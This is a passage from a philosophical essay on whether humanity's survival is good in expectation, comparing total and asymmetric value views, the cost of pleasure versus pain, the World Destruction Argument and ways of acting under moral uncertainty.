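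They reach their more optimistic conclusion because they expect the better futures, in which agents deliberately create what we value, to contain more good than the worse ones contain bad. The conclusion can therefore hold even if most futures aren't good. This reasoning works on the total view, which they assume for this part of their argument. Suppose a future shaped by good aims would contain 10^24 good lives, while one shaped by indifference would contain 10^15 bad lives as a by-product. On the total view, the good future would outweigh the bad one even if the bad one were a hundred million times as likely. On the example function, the good future would have to be 10,000 times as likely as the bad one to make up for it.

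An asymmetric view therefore makes the argument from motives much harder to make. Even if people who want to create happiness far outnumber people who want to create misery, suffering on this scale would also have to be extremely rare as a side effect, and what people want for its own sake is poor evidence about that.

Some of the apparent disagreement about probabilities is actually disagreement about how much good it takes to outweigh the bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz weigh happiness and suffering equally in their main argument, and say that the result would be negative on views that give strong priority to suffering. In draft work that takes moral uncertainty into account, MacAskill estimates that bads should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. Some critics of such optimism hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. All of them could predict the same vast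 future, with 98% of lives happy, and still disagree about whether it was good.

### Does pain cost as much to produce as pleasure?

If future agents can design minds for pleasure or for pain, the value of the future also depends on how much of each they can get from the same resources. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, used "hedonium" to mean matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" to mean its counterpart for pain. He assumed by default that the two would be equally efficient.

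Many people find this hard to believe because the worst pains seem so much more intense than the best pleasures. As Persson and Savulescu point out, MacAskill agrees that they are. But evolution may explain the difference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who credit Shulman with these ideas, note that one deadly injury can reduce an animal's number of descendants by more than any single pleasant event could increase it. Animals also try to escape pain quickly and to prolong pleasure, so pain has to be more intense for them to learn as much from it in less time. Boredom and satiety stop animals from repeating one pleasure forever and neglecting everything else. A designed mind need not be subject to any of these pressures.

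Knutsson replied in 2017 that Shulman's comparison may not mean anything. He asks whether a unit of fear takes more energy to produce than a unit of pride. That can't be answered until someone defines the units, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. One proposal is to count the smallest differences a person can notice, but it is unclear what this means for a fish, let alone for hardware that no one has built. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed to invent the hardware, and it might be easier to invent a machine that suffers than one that feels pleasure.

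There may also be no pleasure as good as the worst pain is bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On such a view, better design could intensify suffering but not improve contentment.

On the total view, whether survival is good in expectation depends heavily on how likely very bad futures are compared with very good ones. The table gives the probability of the bad future, given survival, above which survival is bad in expectation. It assumes that the good and bad futures use the same resources, enough for a million billion lives of either kind if pleasure and pain take equal resources to produce. If either takes a tenth of the resources, there are ten times as many lives of that kind.

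| Cost of pleasure and pain | Total view | Example function |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,001 |
| Pleasure ten times cheaper | 10 in 11 | 1 in 10,001 |
| Pain ten times cheaper | 1 in 11 | 1 in 100,001 |

Under the example function, producing pleasure with fewer resources makes no difference, because the good future has already reached the ceiling. The resources needed to produce pain still matter, because they determine how many victims there are. But even if pain took a hundred times as many resources as pleasure, the threshold would rise only to 1 in 101, so someone who accepts a ceiling like this one has reason to worry about very bad futures whatever the answer to Shulman's question.

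### Surveys and personal estimates

Most published estimates are about extinction, or about a category that includes it. MacAskill cites several to support his view that humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked how likely various long-run effects of human-level AI were, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. The survey gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent who feared mass suffering would have put that in the same category. Another question combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment.

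*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median estimate of a 1% risk of extinction by 2100, while experts on the risks gave a median of 6%. These figures cover only extinction, not how good or bad a surviving civilisation would be.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, given survival, was less than 1% of the value of the best feasible future, counting extinction as zero. By August 2025, he had raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, after considering how people with different values might trade and compromise.

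It would be easy to read this as a 5–10% chance of a good future, or a 90–95% chance of a bad one, but it is an average and doesn't imply either. Each of these three sets of predictions has an expected value of 7%:

- every future in which humanity survives is 7% as good as the best one;
- there is a 7% chance of the best future, and otherwise the future is worth nothing;
- there is a 10% chance of the best future and a 3% chance of one as bad as the best is good, and otherwise the future is worth nothing.

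The chance of a very bad future is zero in the first two and 3% in the third. MacAskill's 5–10% figure also leaves out some of the futures that matter most here. He defines "survival" as avoiding a near-total loss of value, and he counts both extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI as futures with roughly zero value. If such an AI went on to create suffering minds, their suffering would not lower the figure.

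We also cannot carry MacAskill's 7% figure over to a different value function. On the example function, with the ceiling rescaled to 1, a future with a million billion bad lives scores −10,000. For the average to be 7% of the ceiling, the probability of such a future could be no higher than about 1 in 10,800, even if every other future were perfect. Someone who accepts that function and adopts MacAskill's figure has therefore already assumed that such futures are very unlikely.

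Estimates of the probability of very bad futures are much harder to find. Pettigrew's figure of 1 in 10 million, in the model described earlier, was an assumption made for the calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider threats a serious danger but give no probability that future groups will carry them out. They say they haven't studied the question in depth, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make threats more likely.

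### How far the numbers go

The survey of AI researchers shows why the missing distinction matters. Suppose their median estimate of a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes is right, and that the other 95% leads to the best possible future. If one in 10,000 of the extremely bad outcomes involved a million billion bad lives, and the rest were extinction, then on the example function the risk of mass suffering would matter about as much as the risk of extinction. If the share were one in 500, survival would be bad in expectation. We can't tell from the survey whether the share is one in 500, one in 10,000 or one in a million.

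The argument from motives can settle less the larger the bad future would be. If that future would contain 100 billion bad lives, the threshold for survival is one half, and the argument gives a good reason to think we are below it. If it would contain 10^24 such lives, the threshold is 1 in 10 trillion, and no argument about human motives could justify that much confidence. For sizes in between, the answer depends on numbers that people have to guess.

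*S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* reports no particularly strong arguments for any one distribution of possible futures, and suggests that people's estimates rest largely on intuition. Breaking a probability into steps is of limited help. For instance, someone might put the chance of an AI takeover at 10%, the chance that the AI then creates vast numbers of minds that can suffer at 1%, and the chance that enough of them have bad lives at another 1%. The product is 1 in 100,000. At that probability, very bad futures matter about as much as a 10% risk of extinction on the example function. If each of the three guesses were three times higher, the product would be about 1 in 3,700, and survival would be bad in expectation. If each were three times lower, it would be 1 in 2.7 million, and extinction would be a much larger problem than very bad futures. Nobody has evidence that could narrow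 the second or third guess to within a factor of three.

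## Do these views imply that extinction would be better than survival?

These guesses are so rough that someone who accepts the example function can't rule out that survival is bad in expectation. Many people will take that as a sign the function is wrong, and some will worry about what its supporters might do.

### How survival can come out worse

On the example function, survival is worse than extinction in expectation whenever the expected number of bad lives is above 100 billion, however many good lives we also expect. The expected number is 1,000 billion if there is a one-in-a-million chance of 10^18 bad lives, or if there will certainly be a million billion lives of which one in a thousand is bad. In both cases, the expected value of survival is at most −900. On the total view, survival is worse than extinction only if the expected number of bad lives is greater than the expected number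 of good ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse count this against views that limit the good but not the bad and aggregate them jointly. They think these are the only bounded views on which a mostly great future would be easy to reach. They find it strange that the most plausible view of this kind is also unusually likely to favor extinction. It can favor extinction because a very small chance of a very bad future can outweigh a much larger chance of a near-best one.

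The objection applies even more strongly to separate aggregation without a floor, because on this view survival can be worse than extinction even if we are sure that nearly everyone will be happy.

### What would happen without us?

Extinction might not have a value of 0 if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that these views might not favor extinction if those aliens would be more likely than we are to create a very bad future.

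Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of creating a million billion bad lives and otherwise reaches the ceiling. Survival is worth about −900. Suppose also that if we die out, there is a 10% chance that aliens settle the same region, with the same two possible outcomes. Extinction is then worse than survival if the aliens' risk of a very bad future is more than about nine times ours. If aliens were certain to come, any risk higher than ours would make extinction worse. But nobody knows whether aliens would come or what they would be like.

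Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, lists other ways in which human extinction might fail to reduce suffering. Wild animals would have more room, and he thinks their lives are generally bad, partly because so many die young. Nobody would be left to help them or any beings suffering elsewhere in the universe. Another intelligent species might eventually evolve on Earth and spread through space. But such a species might not have time to evolve before the planet became uninhabitable, and a humanity that never left Earth could not spread suffering beyond it.

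Farmed animals complicate the comparison further. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They rated caged hens −8 and −7 but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, rating them 3 and −8. If nearly all the 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012 had bad lives, and each counted as much as a bad human life, then on the example function two years of farming at that rate would outweigh any number of good lives. Extinction would end farming, but also any chance of people helping wild animals.

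On an asymmetric view, whether survival is better than extinction depends mainly on how much suffering would occur with us and how much would occur without us. The good that survival could bring is worth at most 100, and our uncertainty about either amount of suffering may be far greater than that.

### The World Destruction Argument

R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would favor painlessly killing everyone, which is known as the World Destruction Argument. Knutsson notes that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published it as an objection to his own theory in 1955, three years before Smart.

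Knutsson replies that equally serious versions of the argument apply to ordinary utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize happiness minus suffering. If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, ordinary utilitarianism also implies that killing everyone would be right. It can imply this even when the future would be wonderful. If someone could kill the inhabitants of a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who would be slightly happier in total, ordinary utilitarianism would require the killing. Negative utilitarianism would not require it, since the replacement would not reduce suffering.

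Some critics of negative utilitarianism accept part of this. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* quotes the philosopher Johan Gustafsson conceding that many common objections to the theory have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and so do little to show which of the two is better.

The example function is vulnerable to both versions, but to different degrees. A negative utilitarian would end a paradise to prevent one pinprick, whereas on the example function a paradise of 900 billion good lives still scores 90 if some of them contain pinpricks. Replacement is also less attractive than on the total view. If replacing the inhabitants led to 9,900 billion good lives instead of 900 billion, the gain would be 9,000 on the total view but 9 on the example function, where no replacement could gain more than 10. But if the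 900 billion good lives came with 100 billion bad ones, ending that world would be better according to the example function, though not according to the total view.

Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something bad is less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. His examples are euthanizing an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to attack the public. But most of the people who would die in an extinction are neither suffering like the animal nor dangerous like the attacker, and killing them to avoid a small risk to others would be very different from either case.

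His conclusion only compares these theories. If he is right, the World Destruction Argument is no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. But someone who thinks no acceptable theory could require killing everyone still has a reason to reject both, or at least to reject the idea that we should always do whatever has the best results.

### Risk aversion without a ceiling

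In Pettigrew's model, a risk-averse person can prefer extinction even if they put no limit on the value of good outcomes. A donor can do nothing, give to a "Happy Future Fund" that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, or give to a "Quiet End Foundation" that raises the risk of a peaceful, painless extinction by the same amount. Value is measured in years of extraordinarily happy life. A long happy future is worth 10^19 units, a long miserable one −10^19, a middling one 10^11, and extinction within a century 10^4.

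A donor who maximizes expected value would choose the Happy Future Fund, because that donation adds about a billion units, whereas saving a hundred young children would add around 7,000 years of life.

In Buchak's theory of risk-averse choice, we apply a "risk function" to the probability of doing at least as well as an outcome and to the probability of doing better. The outcome's weight is the first result minus the second. In Pettigrew's main example, the risk function raises probabilities to the power of 1.5 or slightly more. Someone with this risk function would rather have 72 of something for certain than an 80% chance of 100. The table shows the results for a power of 1.5 before any donation, in billions of units.

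| Future | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 |
| Middling | about 99% | 99 | 99 |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −1,000 | −1,500 |
| Total | | about 99,100 | about −1,085 |

A donor with this attitude to risk should prefer the Quiet End Foundation to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the Happy Future Fund.

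Pettigrew tests this result by changing the model, for instance by supposing that the happy future also contains great art and science, whose value has no counterpart in the miserable one. With a power of 1.5, the result holds unless such things make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. With a power of 1.6, it holds even if they make the happy future eight times as valuable.

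But the verdict depends heavily on the happy future being so unlikely. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, the happy future would still be a hundred times as likely. With a power of 1.5, the weights would be about 3.2% and 0.15%, and survival would be far better than extinction. Many longtermists would consider 10% much more realistic than 1 in 100,000.

The same change does not alter what the example function implies. Each long future contains 100 million billion lives, so the happy one would add 10 to expected value and the miserable one would subtract 100,000. The results differ because Pettigrew changes the decision rule and leaves the value function alone. His donor thinks a vast happy future is enormously valuable but gives little weight to a small chance of it. Someone who accepts the example function weights outcomes by their ordinary probabilities but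 thinks a vast happy future is not much better than a moderately large one.

The two arguments also have different implications when there is no risk. If we could guarantee a vast future in which 99% of people were happy, Pettigrew's donor would choose it over extinction, however risk-averse the donor was. But on the example function, that future would be worse than extinction.

Pettigrew then argues that even people who are not risk-averse should reach his conclusion. He imagines the leader of a group of roped climbers. She must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section, and she can't consult the others. Most would want to go on, but a few would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when we might harm people, we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious among them. Many future people will probably be cautious, so we should be cautious on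 their behalf.

Pettigrew does not advise anyone to act on this. The published version presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction. In the earlier draft, he says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and hopes readers will think more carefully about risk rather than redirect their donations or abandon effective altruism.

### Reducing the risk of a bad future directly

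In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh respond to each step of Pettigrew's argument. They first deny that we usually need to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They suggest that the climber should turn back because people generally think it wrong to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation also fits cases where Pettigrew's principle seems wrong. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has consented, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient is.

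Their next reply is that our choices affect who will exist, and therefore what attitudes to risk people will have. Suppose you could have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your stable thirties. The earlier child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. If you have the earlier child, that child's caution implies that you should have waited. If you wait, the later child's love of risk implies that you should not have. Following the risk attitudes of the person you affect therefore can't help you decide, because either choice would turn out to be wrong.

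Neither reply affects the argument from an asymmetric value function, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's third reply, that reducing future risks directly might be better than hastening extinction, applies to both arguments. They have in mind, for example, work to prevent permanent totalitarianism or the persistence of factory farming and war. For any given reduction in the risk of a miserable future, it is better to make good futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

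In the earlier example, a 1-in-1,000 risk of a million billion bad lives makes the value of survival about −900. Extinction would raise this to 0, but removing the risk would raise it to 100. Even removing only nine-tenths of the risk would do about as well as extinction.

One could object that these threats are hard to eliminate and might return. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that trying to cause extinction could make a miserable future more likely. They don't think everyone would ever agree to stop having children, so any realistic attempt would involve violence. War, for example, causes suffering and damages the international cooperation needed to make the world better.

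They also describe a case in which risk aversion and concern about suffering favor opposite choices. Each of two planets will become a utopia, worth 100, or a dystopia, worth −100. There is a 70% chance that both become utopias and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. Humanity can die out now, or wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent civilization from arising there, which has a 50% chance of being possible. Someone moderately risk-averse who would rather have two empty planets than take the gamble should still choose immediate extinction, which has a value of −2, compared with −15.5 for waiting. Waiting is worse because it adds a middling outcome, two empty planets, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

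Someone who maximizes expected value on an asymmetric view would wait. If the dystopia is worth −1,000 instead of −100, the expected value is −230 for immediate extinction and −115 for waiting, because waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet. Concern about suffering is therefore sometimes a reason to keep humanity going, even for someone who thinks our own future has negative expected value.

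### Learning, catastrophe and cooperation

Survival also gives people time to find out whether their future is likely to be good and to change course if it isn't. In the example, if later generations noticed and averted the danger 95% of the time, the risk of the very bad future would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, and survival would be worth about 50 instead of −900.

How much the ability to correct mistakes helps depends on who would be in control. A cruel ruler with obedient AI might know how much suffering there was and not want to reduce it, and people who wanted to change course might no longer have the power. The ability to correct mistakes therefore helps more with suffering that people cause by accident than with suffering that powerful people want. It is a good reason to preserve open societies and prevent anyone from gaining permanent control, but it doesn't guarantee that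 survival is worth the risk.

Many disasters would leave survivors, who could still create a very bad future. If a catastrophe made the survivors ten times as likely to do so, the value of survival in the example would fall from −900 to about −9,900. Survivors might recover with better institutions, but this is not guaranteed. So someone who thinks extinction would be better than survival still has strong reason to fear war and social collapse.

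People who hold these views also have practical reasons to cooperate with the great majority who want humanity to continue. Knutsson thinks that both negative and ordinary utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise, partly because it improves their chance of achieving what matters most to them. People who worry about s-risks are few and need allies in government and in AI companies. They would lose those allies, and deserve to, if they seemed willing to sacrifice everyone else.

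Knutsson also describes a less familiar argument for restraint, based on a theory of choice that treats your decision as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a very large universe, there may be many agents who reason as you do but have other values. If you override everyone else's values, you should expect more of them to override yours. He counts your decision as only one piece of evidence, but says it could matter a great deal if there are enough such agents and the stakes are high.

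### A better outcome is not a permission to act

All these arguments depend on facts that could have been different. If our only reason not to kill everyone is that it would probably backfire, we have no objection in a case where it would work. Knutsson makes this point about a common defense of utilitarianism, that moral people will develop habits that stop them from such killing. The habits may be useful, but on an act-utilitarian theory the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results.

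A more secure answer is that a value function ranks outcomes but doesn't determine what we may do to bring them about, though consequentialists combine these two judgements. In one well-known case, a doctor could save five patients by killing a sixth and giving them the organs. We can agree that five survivors are better than one and still think that the doctor must not do it. Likewise, someone could rank extinction above survival and hold that nobody may kill, or deceive people about a danger to their lives, to bring it about.

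MacAskill and Moorhouse draw the same distinction for unbounded views, on which a tiny chance of a vast future is better than a guaranteed utopia. One could accept this ranking and still hold that the gamble is prohibited. MacAskill also says that his argument for improving the future does not imply that we should maximize the good by any means. He is not arguing that we should abandon common sense when abstract reasoning supports something that seems wrong or harmful.

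The more realistic questions are about less drastic choices. Knutsson (2022), a draft on permissible paths to extinction, considers only moderate acts, such as setting priorities and weighing risks, and argues that many of them are permissible. It is very different to harm someone than to decline to fund a project that lowers extinction risk because one thinks other work is more valuable, though both can affect humanity's chance of survival.

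However, moral limits don't answer MacAskill and Moorhouse's objection, because it is about the ranking itself. Suppose we learn that, a few centuries from now, everyone will freely decide not to have children, and humanity will end without violence or distress. If survival would otherwise have been worth −900, the example function implies that this is good news, even if there was a 99.9% chance of the best possible future. Nobody in this case does anything wrong, so a rule against killing can't explain why this implication seems mistaken. Supporters of the function have to accept the implication, estimate a much lower risk of a very bad future, or change the function.

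## What should someone do who is unsure which view is right?

Few people who have weighed these implications will feel certain that any one view is right. Someone might think the total view has a 60% chance of being right and an asymmetric view has a 30% chance. Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences, and they disagree about how to act on them.

One policy is to follow the theory one has the most credence in. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, shows how this can go wrong. Jenny has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. Option A is worth 100 on the first theory and −100 on the second, option B is the reverse, and option C is worth 99 on both. Under this policy Jenny chooses A, even though C is worth only 1 less if the first theory is right and 199 more if the second is.

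The policy's recommendation also depends on how we count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly between ten versions of it. That person's favourite theory is egoism, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%. Asymmetric views are just as easy to split, since each possible ceiling on the value of good things gives a different view.

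The leading alternative treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We calculate an option's expected moral value by multiplying its value on each theory by our credence in that theory and adding up the results. Jenny's options then score 2, −2 and 99. An unlikely theory can determine the choice if the stakes are much higher under it than under the others, and an asymmetric view with no limit on badness seems to be such a theory.

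### Three views and four futures

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with three utilitarian views: one with no bounds, one with upper and lower bounds, and one with only an upper bound. The last is an asymmetric view with joint aggregation.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
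| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

They then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, taken here to be the worst future. On the asymmetric view, the safety-focused option is worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, and the upside-focused one is worth 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −999.3.

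| Option | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |

If the three views get equal credence, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction, even though it is clearly better than extinction on two of them. Much less credence in the asymmetric view would be enough to reject the upside-focused option. If credence is split between only the unbounded and asymmetric views, the safety-focused option is better once credence in the asymmetric view exceeds about 1 in 1,820.

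But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, and the views don't imply this. We can multiply all of a theory's values by the same positive number without changing how it ranks any outcomes or gambles. If we divide the asymmetric column by 10,000, so that the worst future scores −1 on every view, the upside-focused option scores higher, 0.37 to 0.27.

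### Choosing a scale

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject every scale that fixes the distance between two of the futures in the table, because the values of the best and worst feasible futures depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, this meant that the best feasible future was over a billion times better than it had seemed. If we still score that future as 1, the score of anything of a familiar size falls to less than a billionth of what it was. So someone who learned this would have to start almost ignoring the unbounded view in everyday choices, which seems absurd.

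MacAskill and Moorhouse find variance normalisation more plausible. Variance measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average, given some probability for each possible outcome. The method rescales the theories to have the same variance, to try to give equal influence to theories in which we have equal credence. With this method, they find the two options nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

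However, the result depends on the probabilities we use to measure the spread. The table shows the average scores for three ways of assigning probabilities to the four futures, again with equal credence in the three views.

| Best | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
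| 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% | 0.72 | 1.55 |

When the best and worst futures are both rare, nearly all outcomes score close to zero on the unbounded view. Equalizing the variances then stretches that view's scale, which strongly favors the upside-focused option. Rozendal doubts that we can apply this method without being arbitrary, because we don't know the full range of possible futures or how to assign probabilities to them.

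Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, the method might still give high-stakes theories too little weight. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding views on helping the poor and "Dudeism", a joke religion that teaches people to take it easy. Normalisation gives both equal influence, although far more seems to be at stake if Singer is right. Likewise, if the worst future scored −10 million instead of −10,000 on an asymmetric view, the results in the first row of the table would not change.

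In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson adds that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory one has any credence in. He shows that following one's favourite theory has the same problem.

### Agreeing about the bad

MacAskill and Moorhouse also try comparing the views in pairs. The unbounded and asymmetric views both treat badness as linear, so they agree about every choice that involves only bads. It is natural to assume that a given amount of suffering is equally bad on both. The two bounded views agree about every choice between good futures, so we can give them the same difference in value between extinction and the ceiling.

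On this scale, we leave the unbounded column unchanged and divide both bounded columns by 10,000. The upside-focused option now scores 0.17 and the safety-focused option 0.017. If someone splits their credence between the unbounded and asymmetric views, the safety-focused option wins only if they give the asymmetric view at least about 85%, up from 1 in 1,820 before.

The pairwise method is what Greaves and Ord call a content-based approach in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017). Such an approach uses the questions on which two theories agree to set a common scale for the questions on which they disagree. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, similarly looks for classes of theories that share enough principles to be comparable.

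This approach suits the example function well because the function differs from the total view only in how much good lives add once there are many of them.

The comparison is harder for a view on which ten good lives always offset one bad one. Rozendal points out that such a view might value good lives a tenth as much as the total view does, or might count bad lives as ten times worse. Someone with equal credence in the two views should count a good life as 0.55 of a bad one in the first case, but only about 0.18 in the second.

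People's reasons for accepting an asymmetric view may help settle this. Someone who accepts a ceiling on the value of good lives because of the Repugnant Conclusion or the value of variety has changed their mind about good lives, but has no new reason to think suffering is worse. Someone who accepts an asymmetric view because torture is so terrible may think the total view underestimates how bad it is, and could reasonably use a scale on which bad things matter more.

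The choice of scale also affects whether survival is good in expectation. Suppose the good and the very bad future each have a million billion lives, and someone is unsure whether to accept the example function or the total view. The table shows what the probability of the very bad future, given survival, must exceed for survival to be bad in expectation.

| Credence in the example function | Same scale for bad lives | Same scale for the best future |
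|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 102 |
| 50% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5,002 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,901 |
| 100% | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 10,001 |

If the two views are scaled to agree about bad lives, even 1% credence in the total view makes survival look much better to someone who otherwise accepts the example function. If they are instead scaled to agree about the value of the best future, someone who otherwise accepts the total view will think survival looks much worse after giving the example function even 1% credence. With a 10% risk of extinction, very bad futures become a larger problem than extinction when their probability is a tenth of the figure in the table. For someone with equal credence in the two views, that is about 1 in 30 on the first scale and 1 in 50,000 on the second.

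MacAskill and Moorhouse draw two tentative conclusions. One is that the unbounded view should usually have the most influence in choices between options that are all better than extinction, because the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on that view. On the pairwise scale, the gap is 10,000 times larger. Under variance normalisation, which view has the larger gap again depends on the probabilities. With those in the middle row of the earlier table, the gap is 2.05 on the unbounded view and 2.18 on the view with bounds in both directions. The conclusion also doesn't cover options that risk a very bad future, which are the ones an asymmetric view is mainly about.

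They also conclude that plausible ways of comparing theories can disagree about which option is best, and that some are sensitive to both the best and the worst outcomes while others are sensitive mostly to the worst. The calculations here support this. The claim that a small credence in an asymmetric view is enough to make very bad futures the priority depends on a particular scale, which is not the most natural one for a view like the example function.

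### What happens when populations are very large?

Greaves and Ord argue that the scale used to compare theories matters less in choices about enormous populations. They compare the total view with several rivals, including the view that only average wellbeing matters, Hurka's theories, and theories that count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. As the number of possible future people grows, the loss from extinction grows without limit on the total view, while the rivals that favour risking extinction do so only by a limited amount. With a large enough future population, the total view therefore determines what to do, however little credence it has, as long as the scale does not change with population size.

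With realistic numbers, the stakes may be large enough for the total view to decide the choice even at low credence. In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years with seven billion people per century, and everyone now alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice's net gain on the total view is 99 times its loss on a theory that counts only existing people. Credence in the total view therefore needs to be only about 1% of the credence in the rival theory for the sacrifice to be favored.

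The total view will overpower another theory unless that theory counts against the total view's choice by an amount that also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubted that any plausible theory would do this. Rozendal answers that asymmetric views can. This is true of views with a fixed exchange rate, but a view with a ceiling on the good meets the condition only when the number of bad lives grows too. If a larger future adds only happy people, the example function can never count more than 100 for or against it, so the total view eventually determines the choice.

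Most large futures would contain some bad lives. Suppose a share f of n billion lives is bad, and both theories count a bad life equally. The future is worth (1 − 2f)·n on the total view and, when n is very large, about 100 − f·n on the example function. If our credence in the total view is p, and the rest is in the example function, the future has positive expected moral value when

p > f/(1 − f)

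If 1% of lives are bad, a credence in the total view of just over 1% is enough. If 10% are bad, it has to be above 11%, and if a third are bad, above 50%. So neither theory automatically determines the result as the number of lives grows.

Someone who is unsure in this way in effect accepts a fixed exchange rate between good and bad lives. Once the ceiling is close, another good life adds value only on the total view, so it counts for p, the credence in that view, while another bad life subtracts 1 on both views. With 10% to 25% credence in the total view, bad lives count for 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. MacAskill gives the same estimate, though he may have reached it differently. A civilisation with 99 good lives for every bad one also no longer becomes a catastrophe as it grows, as long as credence in the total view is above about 1%.

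The drawback is that uncertainty brings back fanaticism about good outcomes. Baker argues that a ceiling on goodness prevents this fanaticism only for people who have no credence in theories without one. On this approach, someone who is 99% sure that goodness has a limit should still give up a good future for a tiny chance of a large enough utopia.

Results like these could be a reason to reject expected moral value. Greaves and Ord accept that this is sometimes right, since a minuscule credence that it is very good to set cats on fire should not influence anyone. But they think people should have at least 1% credence in the total view or something close to it, so heeding it is more like insuring a house than paying Pascal's mugger. The same is true of asymmetric views, which have serious arguments behind them. Giving them less than 1 chance in 1,820 would be overconfident, so calling the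 view unlikely is not enough to dismiss the table's first result.

### Giving each theory a limited say

Other approaches limit how much any one theory can influence a decision. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that people who are morally uncertain should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to their credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the person should do. Newberry and Ord tentatively recommend "proportional chances voting", in which an option with a third of the votes has a one-third chance of winning. A majority then has a reason to compromise, because it can't ignore everyone else.

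Suppose the three views in the table each have a third of the delegates. Only the delegates for the unbounded view prefer the upside-focused option, so without a deal that option has a one-third chance of winning. Now suppose someone proposes a compromise with a 40% chance of the best future, a 40% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 20% chance of extinction and no chance of dystopia.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
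|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without a deal | 0.23 | 0.71 | −333 |
| Compromise | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

All the delegates prefer the compromise to the vote. Delegates for the unbounded view give up some chance of the best future, but the compromise still makes that future much more likely than the safety-focused option would. Those for the asymmetric view avoid any risk of dystopia. The three columns don't need a common scale, because multiplying a column by any positive number leaves its delegates' preferences unchanged.

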